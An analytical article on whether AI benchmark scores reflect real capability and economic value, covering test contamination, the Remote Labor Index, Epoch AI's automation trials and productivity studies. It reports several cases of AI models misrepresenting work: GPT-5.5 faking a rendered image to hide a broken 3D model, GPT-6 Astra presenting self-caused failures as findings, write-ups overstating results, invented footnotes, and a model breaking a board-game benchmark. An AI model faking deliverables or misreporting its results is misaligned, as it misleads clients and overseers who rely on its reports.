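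They did, but only by 0.12 units on average, equal to two or three months of progress among leading models. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into random groups. On average, 22% of the random splits produced a difference at least as large as the real one (p = 0.22), so the difference is not statistically significant. The p-value ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark fixed the scale.

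A difference of 0.12 is small compared with a year's progress, but not compared with the gaps between rival models. GPT-5 led o3 by 0.14 on the same scale, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 of one another. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily fail to detect inflation large enough to change which model ranks first.

It also can't detect inflation that affects every test. If practice on exam-style questions raises scores equally in both groups, both capability estimates rise and the difference between them stays at zero.

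Publishing a score is also a weak sign that a developer trained for the test. One result from one company puts a benchmark in the reported group for all models, including those whose developers ignored it. A company can train for a test without publishing its score. If developers had trained for two-thirds of the reported benchmarks and one-third of the others, the measured difference would be only a third of the true effect. A measured difference of 0.12 would then mean real inflation of about 0.36, or six to eight months of progress.

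The comparison could also overstate the inflation. The benchmarks that Ho and colleagues class as unreported include a factory-building game, creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. Models may be less capable at such tasks, which would make their scores slightly lower even if no one had trained for the reported tests.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took a different approach and gave every model the same preparation before testing it. They studied 56 open models from the period up to 2024, so their figures are now history. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers' technical reports began to describe pretraining data that resembled test questions. Their formula for a model's accuracy A was

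A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above the guessing rate r, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, the college-level multiple-choice test, and 19 points on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test.

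The researchers then *fine-tuned* every model, training it further on a narrower set of examples. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, which is indistinguishable from zero. Older models gained far more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar examples.

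The researchers also created such a lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. Further training of both groups removed the difference.

Leaked questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models on two other tests, one of which was the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Newer models had no advantage under the standard scoring method, which checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. When the researchers instead listed the four options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. Memorised questions should have helped under both methods, so skill at multiple choice is the likelier cause.

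The newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K may have reflected a real advantage in school mathematics, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems might teach a model some mathematics as well as the style of the test. If so, anyone using the newer models for school mathematics would have benefited, even though other developers could easily match them.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reduce this problem by giving the model only one known correct answer to learn from. They first apply reinforcement learning to that single problem, which teaches the model what the task looks like. The model then answers each benchmark question many times, and training rewards the answer it gives most often, whether or not that answer is right.

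They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model from Alibaba, and to versions of it given extra training in reasoning. In the published scores, those versions led the original by 27 points on average. After all the models went through the procedure, the lead almost disappeared. One exception, a version trained on the output of DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model, kept its lead, so some of the extra training had added real ability.

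Models that practise on a test's own questions, even without the answers, might score higher only because they have adapted to those questions. Wang and Heckel checked for this by having models practise on half of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and testing them on the other half. The models scored almost equally well on both halves, so they had not merely adapted to particular questions.

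The 27-point figure relies on scores from the original papers, so differences in prompts and settings may account for part of it. The main experiments used models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which are much smaller than commercial systems. They show that researchers in a popular line of work on small models had mistaken familiarity for reasoning, but they don't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's score on any test comes from familiarity.

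Unfamiliarity with a test can also make a score too low. Wang and Heckel tried a clinical test in which a model must diagnose a patient from their history, examination and laboratory results. Base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, did poorly at first. After the same procedure, their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors, so a hospital that had looked only at the original scores would have rejected a model that needed a little preparation.

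### Fresh questions

Researchers can detect leaked questions by writing new ones of the same kind and difficulty and comparing scores. The best-known case for language models is GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 problems that a team at Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K. The worst-affected models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

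New problems in the same format, like those in a private set, can't show whether a model has practiced that format. The small gaps on GSM1k are therefore compatible with the 19-point lead on GSM8K that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attributed to unequal preparation for the test.

Greg Burnham makes a similar distinction about GPQA Diamond. He said on Epoch AI's podcast that he is "pretty sure" models with good scores can also answer other questions of that type, but he is less sure that this ability carries over to doing science.

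### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

Leaks did more obvious damage to SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in open-source software. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the company's evidence for abandoning the benchmark.

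OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the faulty tasks, the checks required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one task's checks required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the task description. Another 26 tasks had checks for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining seven had other faults.

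The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be somewhat higher, but o3 could reliably solve the 362 unaudited tasks, so their checks must accept at least some correct repairs.

Leaked solutions raise scores, even on a benchmark whose faulty tasks lower them. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks legitimately, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best published score, which had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Larger gains would require information that the tasks didn't provide. GPT-5.2 apparently had such information, because it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden checks required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

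Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, so outside knowledge could have added at most that much on the nearly impossible tasks, though it may also have helped on ordinary ones. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task in the benchmark. Each reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI did not say how many tasks had leaked, so the total inflation is unknown.

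OpenAI went further and concluded that higher scores on the test no longer reflect meaningful progress in software development. Most of the 500 tasks have no known fault, so its evidence is a better reason to distrust the last few points than to dismiss the whole score. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning revealed fewer leaks and did not elicit a complete repair.

Other benchmarks have similar faults, as Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath showed. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that one benchmark had passed Epoch AI's latest reviews, three were flawed, and four had too little published information for a verdict.

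### Private versions and the dispute over Llama 4

Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing on LM Arena favours companies with the resources to test many versions of a model. The site's operators replied that any developer may submit versions for testing, and that submitting more of them is not unfair to rivals.

This adds more luck when the private ratings are less precise. Suppose 27 versions, the number Meta tested, are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 Elo points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high, which would imply a 53% win rate in what is really an even contest. New votes after the release would remove that advantage if the site based the published rating on them alone. The developer would still benefit from having found the style that voters like best, which is a real preference but is little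 evidence of accuracy.

Style had a much larger effect with Llama 4. Meta's experimental version of Maverick reached second place on LM Arena in April 2025. The version Meta had released to the public ranked around 32nd when LM Arena added it. LM Arena's operators said that Meta had not followed their policy as they expected, and changed their rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test sets. LeCun's later remark about fudged results is consistent with that denial, because he spoke of using different models for different benchmarks. The difference between the two versions of Maverick can explain the fall in rank without any leaked questions.

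### Breaking a board game

A test can also produce misleading scores when nobody has trained for it. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models improve with experience by having them play an obscure board game repeatedly and take notes. Epoch AI chose the game partly because models were unlikely to have memorised it.

When the benchmark came out in July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence of learning. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that three later models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten playthroughs. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra had found "a creative way to break" the benchmark.

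An obscure game protects against memorised strategies, but a model can still win in a way the test's makers overlooked. Finding such a way may take considerable ingenuity, so the result is not evidence that Astra is a weak model. However, points won that way don't measure whether a model learns from experience, and the evaluator has to read what the model did because the score alone doesn't show how it won them.

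### Levels and rankings

Training for tests has raised some language models' scores more than others, which makes it harder for buyers to compare them. On ImageNet, it raised all models' scores roughly equally. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that some language model families looked clearly better than others until all were given the same training for the test. Wang and Heckel compared open models from several developers on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, and found that the models ranked quite differently on the two. After all the models were given the same preparation, the rankings agreed much more closely.

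Some models have been trained for the tests more than others, and this has changed their rankings as well as their scores, at least among open models. The measured effects are large for MMLU and GSM8K in models from before 2025, and for competition mathematics in small models. Leaks helped several commercial models on SWE-bench Verified, but nobody has published an estimate of how much they raised scores on the whole test. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed by 37 points when ARC Prize used a different harness, which is more than any of these estimates of the effect of training.

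Evidence about score inflation is scarcest for the leading models of late 2026. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro did not do significantly worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen, but that check can't detect training on similar problems. No comparable experiment appears to exist for ARC-AGI-2 or GDPval. Wang and Heckel's procedure requires access to a model's weights, so only developers, or evaluators they give access to, could run it on closed models.

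## Do models with high scores do real work well?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can produce work that meets a client's brief. Most of its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already finished when the researchers bought copies. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, audio editing and data analysis. Each has a written brief, any files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. Half took the professional 11.5 hours or less, and the median price was $200. The researchers keep all but ten of the projects private.

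### How graders judge a project

For each project, three evaluators open the model's files and compare them with the professional's. The model succeeds if a majority judge that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the model succeeds. In early trials, Mazeika and colleagues found that checklists often weren't enough, because a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

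The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is little evidence that they agreed on which work was good enough, because nearly all the work they saw was a failure. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The evaluators also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each project, which is enough time to notice a missing file but perhaps not a wrong measurement in a floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the models' work becomes more complex.

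### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%, and GPT-5 succeeded on four. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 at the professionals' prices, 1.2% of the total for all 240, so it mostly completed cheaper jobs.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' comments on about 400 deliverables. They found that 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% had missing parts, and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. One client brief called for an eight-minute video, but the model produced an eight-second one. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. The successes were mainly audio editing, images such as logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

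The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that created the index with the data company Scale AI, published new results in July 2026. Its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that newer model at high effort.

| Results from | Model | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
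| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
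| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Some of the rise came from a better test setup. In July, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's own coding tool, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. All three models had this setup, and Fable 5 still did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8, though its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more.

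Those budgets are large for work with a median price of $200. If every project had used Fable 5's full $150 budget, each success would have cost about $950. The real cost was lower, because the organisers set the budget so that most projects would finish within it. But a client would also have to pay someone to check which work was good.

Fable 5.2 nearly doubled Opus 5.5's rate on the index but had only a small lead on other practical tests in Anthropic's table. It met 66% of the grading criteria on AA-Briefcase, compared with 61% for Opus, and scored 89% on a test of operating a computer, compared with 87% for Opus. These results are compatible if a client wants every part of a project done properly. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 86% per requirement, it meets all ten on 22% of projects (0.86¹⁰), and at 92% it does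 so on 43%. Real requirements differ in difficulty and failures tend to come together, but a modest improvement on each part can still double the share of projects that a client would accept. The same arithmetic helps explain why scores stayed so low in 2025, since a model with a 65% chance of meeting each requirement would complete about one project in 75.

### Why GDPval scores were higher

Between autumn 2025 and February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose only from 2.5% to about 4%, while the best GDPval score, counting ties, rose from just under 50% to 74%. Both tests compare a model's work with a professional's, so different standards probably explain little of the gap.

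The kind of work explains more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as writing, web search and administration, which are common to many professions, while their own projects often need video, sound or three-dimensional models. They trace many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work. A language model can reread a report it has written, but to check a building design it has to open the right software, look at the result and find any errors. The written reports and charts that agents did complete in 2025 were similar to GDPval's tasks.

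Task length doesn't consistently predict whether models succeed. GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly for tasks that had taken professionals longer. Models finish in minutes some programming and digital art tasks that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

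Scores also depend on what each test leaves out. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, which probably makes it easier than freelancing overall. It also excludes back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect that work on their web-based platform. Software is one of the models' strongest fields, so this exclusion probably lowers their scores. Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that it could do 41.3% of remote work.

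Another problem is that many of the GDPval figures from 2026 come from AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the model's work. The researchers tuned it on older models until its pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On newer models, it passed projects more than twice as often as people did, at 17.9% compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of its 3D model of a bathroom, which was actually untextured and misshapen. A judge would have to operate the 3D software to discover this.

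The judge still put the models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90), so AI grading can be good enough for comparing models whose abilities are far apart, but it is less helpful when two models are close. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and on AA-Briefcase's Elo ratings, where a judge compares the finished work. The two were nearly tied on AA-Briefcase, at 1800 to 1785, and Fable led on the share of criteria met. Mowshowitz considers the jump on the Remote Labor Index more important because it shows that Fable 5.2 can do work that models could not do before. That view is reasonable, at least for design and media projects like those in the index, because human acceptance is the standard a buyer cares about.

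### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

Freelance briefs contain everything the worker needs, whereas employees usually have to find some of it themselves. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes what happened when Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI tools in February 2026. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but many of the page's predictions differed vastly from the original model's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article from data Ho supplied. After giving it about forty comments over two rounds, Ho decided that starting again would be easier than fixing the remaining problems. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied the text of a finished article to the publishing site but made up the footnotes.

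Ho found writing the article easier than building the web page, but he expected AI to succeed at the article later. He gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at the web page by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for publishing. These are one person's guesses, and he spent no more than an hour on each test.

In October, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham ran a larger trial, giving six models 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch AI's work, including graphic design, data centre research and experiment planning. Stewart reports that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task, without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's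 work. However, Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depended on judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only its summary. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but its chart was too crowded to read easily, while a human designer's was simple.

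Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the criteria it met may be the easier ones. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours, and a model's draft meets 65% of the criteria but leaves the parts that take six of those hours. If finding the faults takes another hour, the draft saves the employee three hours. A later model that meets every criterion saves nine hours, or ten once the organisation trusts it enough to skip the checking. Meeting the last 35% of the criteria therefore saves another six or seven hours, at least twice as much as meeting the first 65%. A draft can also save no time. Ho found so many small errors in one that he preferred to rewrite it.

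Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The finding that no task was done acceptably is therefore less striking, because the researchers had already excluded a task the model could usually do. If they keep removing tasks that models can do, the average score could stay flat while models take over more of the work.

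The October trial was also stricter than ordinary office work in one way, because the models got no feedback. By contrast, Ho gave Claude two rounds of comments because colleagues usually comment on his own drafts. Some of the work that Epoch AI would have revised might have become acceptable after brief feedback.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, and again none met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 had just scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. One small research group is a narrow sample of employers, but the contrast suggests that a model can complete a well-specified commission and still be unable to do a staff member's job without supervision.

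### Longer tasks and messier ones

In 2025, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's software tasks, meaning it completed tasks of that length half the time. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was only 26 minutes, so someone who needs that reliability can give it only much shorter tasks. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, cites METR's estimate in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory) that horizons doubled about every seven months, and perhaps as fast as every three months counting only models released after 2024. In February 2026, Epoch AI expected the 50% horizon to reach about one working day by the end of the year.

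These horizons come from tasks with clear instructions and a clear measure of success. Barak argues that models pay a "messiness tax" when they move from such tasks to ordinary work, where the instructions are vaguer and success is harder to define. He is sure that the tax lowers the level of performance, but not convinced that it slows the rate of improvement. The tax may simply multiply the horizon by some constant *c* below 1. If so, real work follows the benchmark trend after a fixed delay of

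delay = d × log₂(1/c)

where *d* is the doubling time. With a doubling time of six months, a model that can handle only a tenth of the benchmark length on messy tasks is 20 months behind. That is a long wait for an employer, but the wait doesn't grow.

Results on operating a computer through its screen provide some support. According to Epoch AI, METR's horizons for such tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than its main figures but grew at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. A five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes. At that growth rate, the gap is what Barak would call a delay of about 32 to 40 months. Models have since become better and faster at this kind of work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

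Using a computer through its screen is awkward for models, but the tasks can have precise goals, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of the vague instructions and shifting standards that Barak has in mind. He calls it an open question whether messiness affects only the level of the horizons and not how fast they grow. If horizons on messy work doubled every nine months instead of every six, the ratio between the two horizons would quadruple in three years. Developers who train mainly on tasks that a program can score could cause this slower growth on messy work, since each new model would improve more on the benchmark than on the job.

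The Remote Labor Index is hard to fit into this framework because success there doesn't fall as projects get longer, so it has no meaningful time horizon. Scores on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months, which shows that recent progress has reached work that people paid for. But every brief in the index is complete by design, which removes much of the messiness of real work.

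### Getting it right every time

An employer also needs to know how often a model fails at things it can normally do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 86%.

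The fall shows that the errors vary from one attempt to the next. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would still score 97% however often it took the test, and its users could learn which questions to avoid. A model that failed at random 3% of the time would answer only 86% of questions correctly five times in a row (0.97⁵). Random errors are harder to manage because a successful trial doesn't show that the next attempt will succeed. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the error rate on everyday questions is probably lower.

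Small error rates add up in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 independent steps without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If it catches and repairs half its mistakes, it will finish with none left 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). This is one reason the critic agent helped in the July tests. A model can also get much better at long projects by noticing more of its errors, even if it makes just as many.

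Models have the most trouble noticing errors when their visual perception is poor. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. A model with this weakness can check a floor plan it drew repeatedly and still miss a misplaced wall.

### Judgement

Many professionals are paid partly to decide what is worth doing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated both results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had prior knowledge of the human method, so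 their results are weaker evidence of invention.

Research often fails for reasons other than a lack of technical skill. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to establish how often this happens. Astra made a similar error at Epoch AI when it carried out the work but drew the wrong conclusion from its own failed runs.

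*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests only how well a model chooses which research to pursue. The model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that newer models did no better than chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*).

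With 92 pairs, a score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the original 60% was barely distinguishable from chance. The rerun is therefore weak evidence that models have become worse at choosing between proposals. The evidence that people do better than models is stronger, and the gap did not close while the same companies' models were solving open problems in mathematics. A mathematical proof is either correct or not, so developers can train models on whether their proofs are correct, but nobody knows for certain which safety proposal will turn out to matter. The experts' preferences are informed guesses, which may be why people match them just 77% of the time.

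## Do better scores bring higher productivity and economic value?

The most direct way to test whether higher-scoring models make people more productive is to assign different models at random to similar people and compare their work. Most uplift studies instead compare people who have an AI system with people who have none, so they can't show how much a better system would add.

### Experiments that vary the model

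In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks using one of 13 language models or none. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. A tenfold increase in training compute made translators 12.3% faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

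For a second paper called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a similar experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing an experiment and making presentation slides. Experts graded the results out of seven. Participants earned $15 for each task that met a minimum standard and another $15 if it got a grade of five or more. Access to any of the 13 models raised base earnings per minute by 81% and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9.

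Moving to a newer model helped much less than starting to use AI at all. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. The cut was 10.7% for analysis and writing. For tasks that involved several steps in other software, it was 4.8% and not statistically significant. By comparison, GDPval win rates tripled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which came out about 15 months apart. At Merali's rate, 15 months of progress would cut a professional's time per task by about 10%.

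Even the 8% may be too high, because Merali counts a model's release date in months since November 2022 and enters the people without AI at month zero. Part of the trend may therefore come from having any AI rather than from having a newer model. On the other hand, participants could use the models only through a basic chat window with limited tools, so the poor result on multi-step tasks is weak evidence about today's agents. The study also relates time saved to release dates and training compute, not to benchmark scores, so it tests the value of newer models rather than of a particular score.

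When the models did the analysis and writing tasks alone, their grades for quality rose by half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged above six. When people used the models, the average grade stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they had. People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Participants with the best models could probably have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged. They may not have recognised that it was better than what they could have written themselves.

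### METR's trials with software developers

METR's early 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that AI can slow people down. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The blogger Dubach recounts that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. The result is now out of date, and a participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* thought that anyone still citing it three months later would be making a mistake.

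In August 2025 METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut the returning developers' time by an estimated 18%, but the interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

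A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven tasks out of ten and 50% on the other three. If all the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 18.5%, but a trial that includes only the first seven will find 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and estimated a speedup of about 20%. This estimate is rough at best because nobody timed the missing tasks.

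METR has since used surveys as well, asking separately about speed and the value of what people produce, because AI may lead someone to do more tasks that matter less (METR, 2026). Surveys can include people who refuse to work without AI, but METR warns that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

### More code, and somewhat more software

Field studies avoid the refusal problem by following people who adopt AI in their ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are packages of code changes that developers submit for approval. The data cover 802 developers. Among the 564 who were active in at least three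 months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI probably caused only part of that doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and their main estimate was a 46% gain. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14% to 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows as people use AI more.

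The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers added proportionally more features and bug fixes. This is good evidence that they weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces, as people may be tempted to do to game a public target. But AI makes long code easy to write, so the growth doesn't show that the extra code was worth having.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, but this is weaker evidence that quality held up than it seems, because people were checking less and automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

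He and colleagues also looked for an extra gain among AI users after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found none that was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that better models added little, because the comparison group had just 36 developers still working without AI after the last release, and the method can't detect an improvement that reached everyone at once.

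A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found larger gains from newer tools. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. The timing of the gains also matched major model launches. However, agents differ from autocomplete in their harness as well as their model, so the larger gains can't all be attributed to better models.

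The gain shrinks at each step from writing code to publishing a finished version:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the extra software. From mid-2025, more new apps appeared on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four sites. More of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. They may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data are consistent with both explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use,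 which could account for much of the benefit.

### Bottlenecks in numbers

Faster coding speeds up a release only as far as the rest of the work allows. Boaz Barak gives a simple formula on Windows on Theory, based on a model by the economist B. Jones. If AI can't speed up a share ρ of the work, and makes the rest λ times faster, output is multiplied by

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

Dubach puts coding at 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. Suppose it is 30%, so ρ is 0.7. If AI halves coding time, the release takes 0.7 + 0.15, or 85%, of the original time, and output rises by 18%. If AI makes coding ten times faster, output rises by 37%. If coding takes no time at all, output rises by 43%, because the other 70% of the work remains. Once coding is ten times faster, further speedups can add at most six more percentage points.

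The gain is smaller if AI creates work elsewhere. Suppose coding was 30% of the original work and reviewing was 20%, and AI's code takes twice as long to review. Even with instant coding, a release would then take 90% of the original time, and output would rise by only 11%. If AI instead made coding instant and halved the time for everything else, the team could produce almost three times as much. Better scores on a test of reviewing or planning could therefore matter more to a firm than another record on a coding test.

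Demirer and colleagues estimate how far AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage. Their estimate of this *elasticity of substitution* is 0.25, where 0 would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions. For example, if AI's output and human effort had equal weight in a stage, doubling the AI's output would raise the stage's output by 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%. This limit is higher if AI also takes over some of the human effort, as it did with code review at the company He and colleagues studied. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers concluded that the impact of AI tools depends on whether they ease these later constraints.

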